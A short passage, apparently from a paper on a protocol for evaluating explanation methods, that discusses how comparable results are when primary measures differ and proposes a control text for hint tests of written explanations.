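The most fundamental objection is that explanations serve purposes too different for one standard. Sokol and Vogt think a single prescriptive formula for evaluation is unlikely to exist, and the protocol doesn't assume one. A bank and a team of developers could both follow it and choose different primary measures, in which case their main results won't be comparable. Publishing the scores for every token reduces this problem, because anyone who prefers another measure can compute it without running the explainers again.

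The steps also apply to written explanations, but they need different controls. For the hint tests, a suitable control is a text that lists everything in the prompt as a reason for the answer. It would have a perfect acknowledgement rate, so the evaluator would see that a second measure is needed to penalise false reasons.
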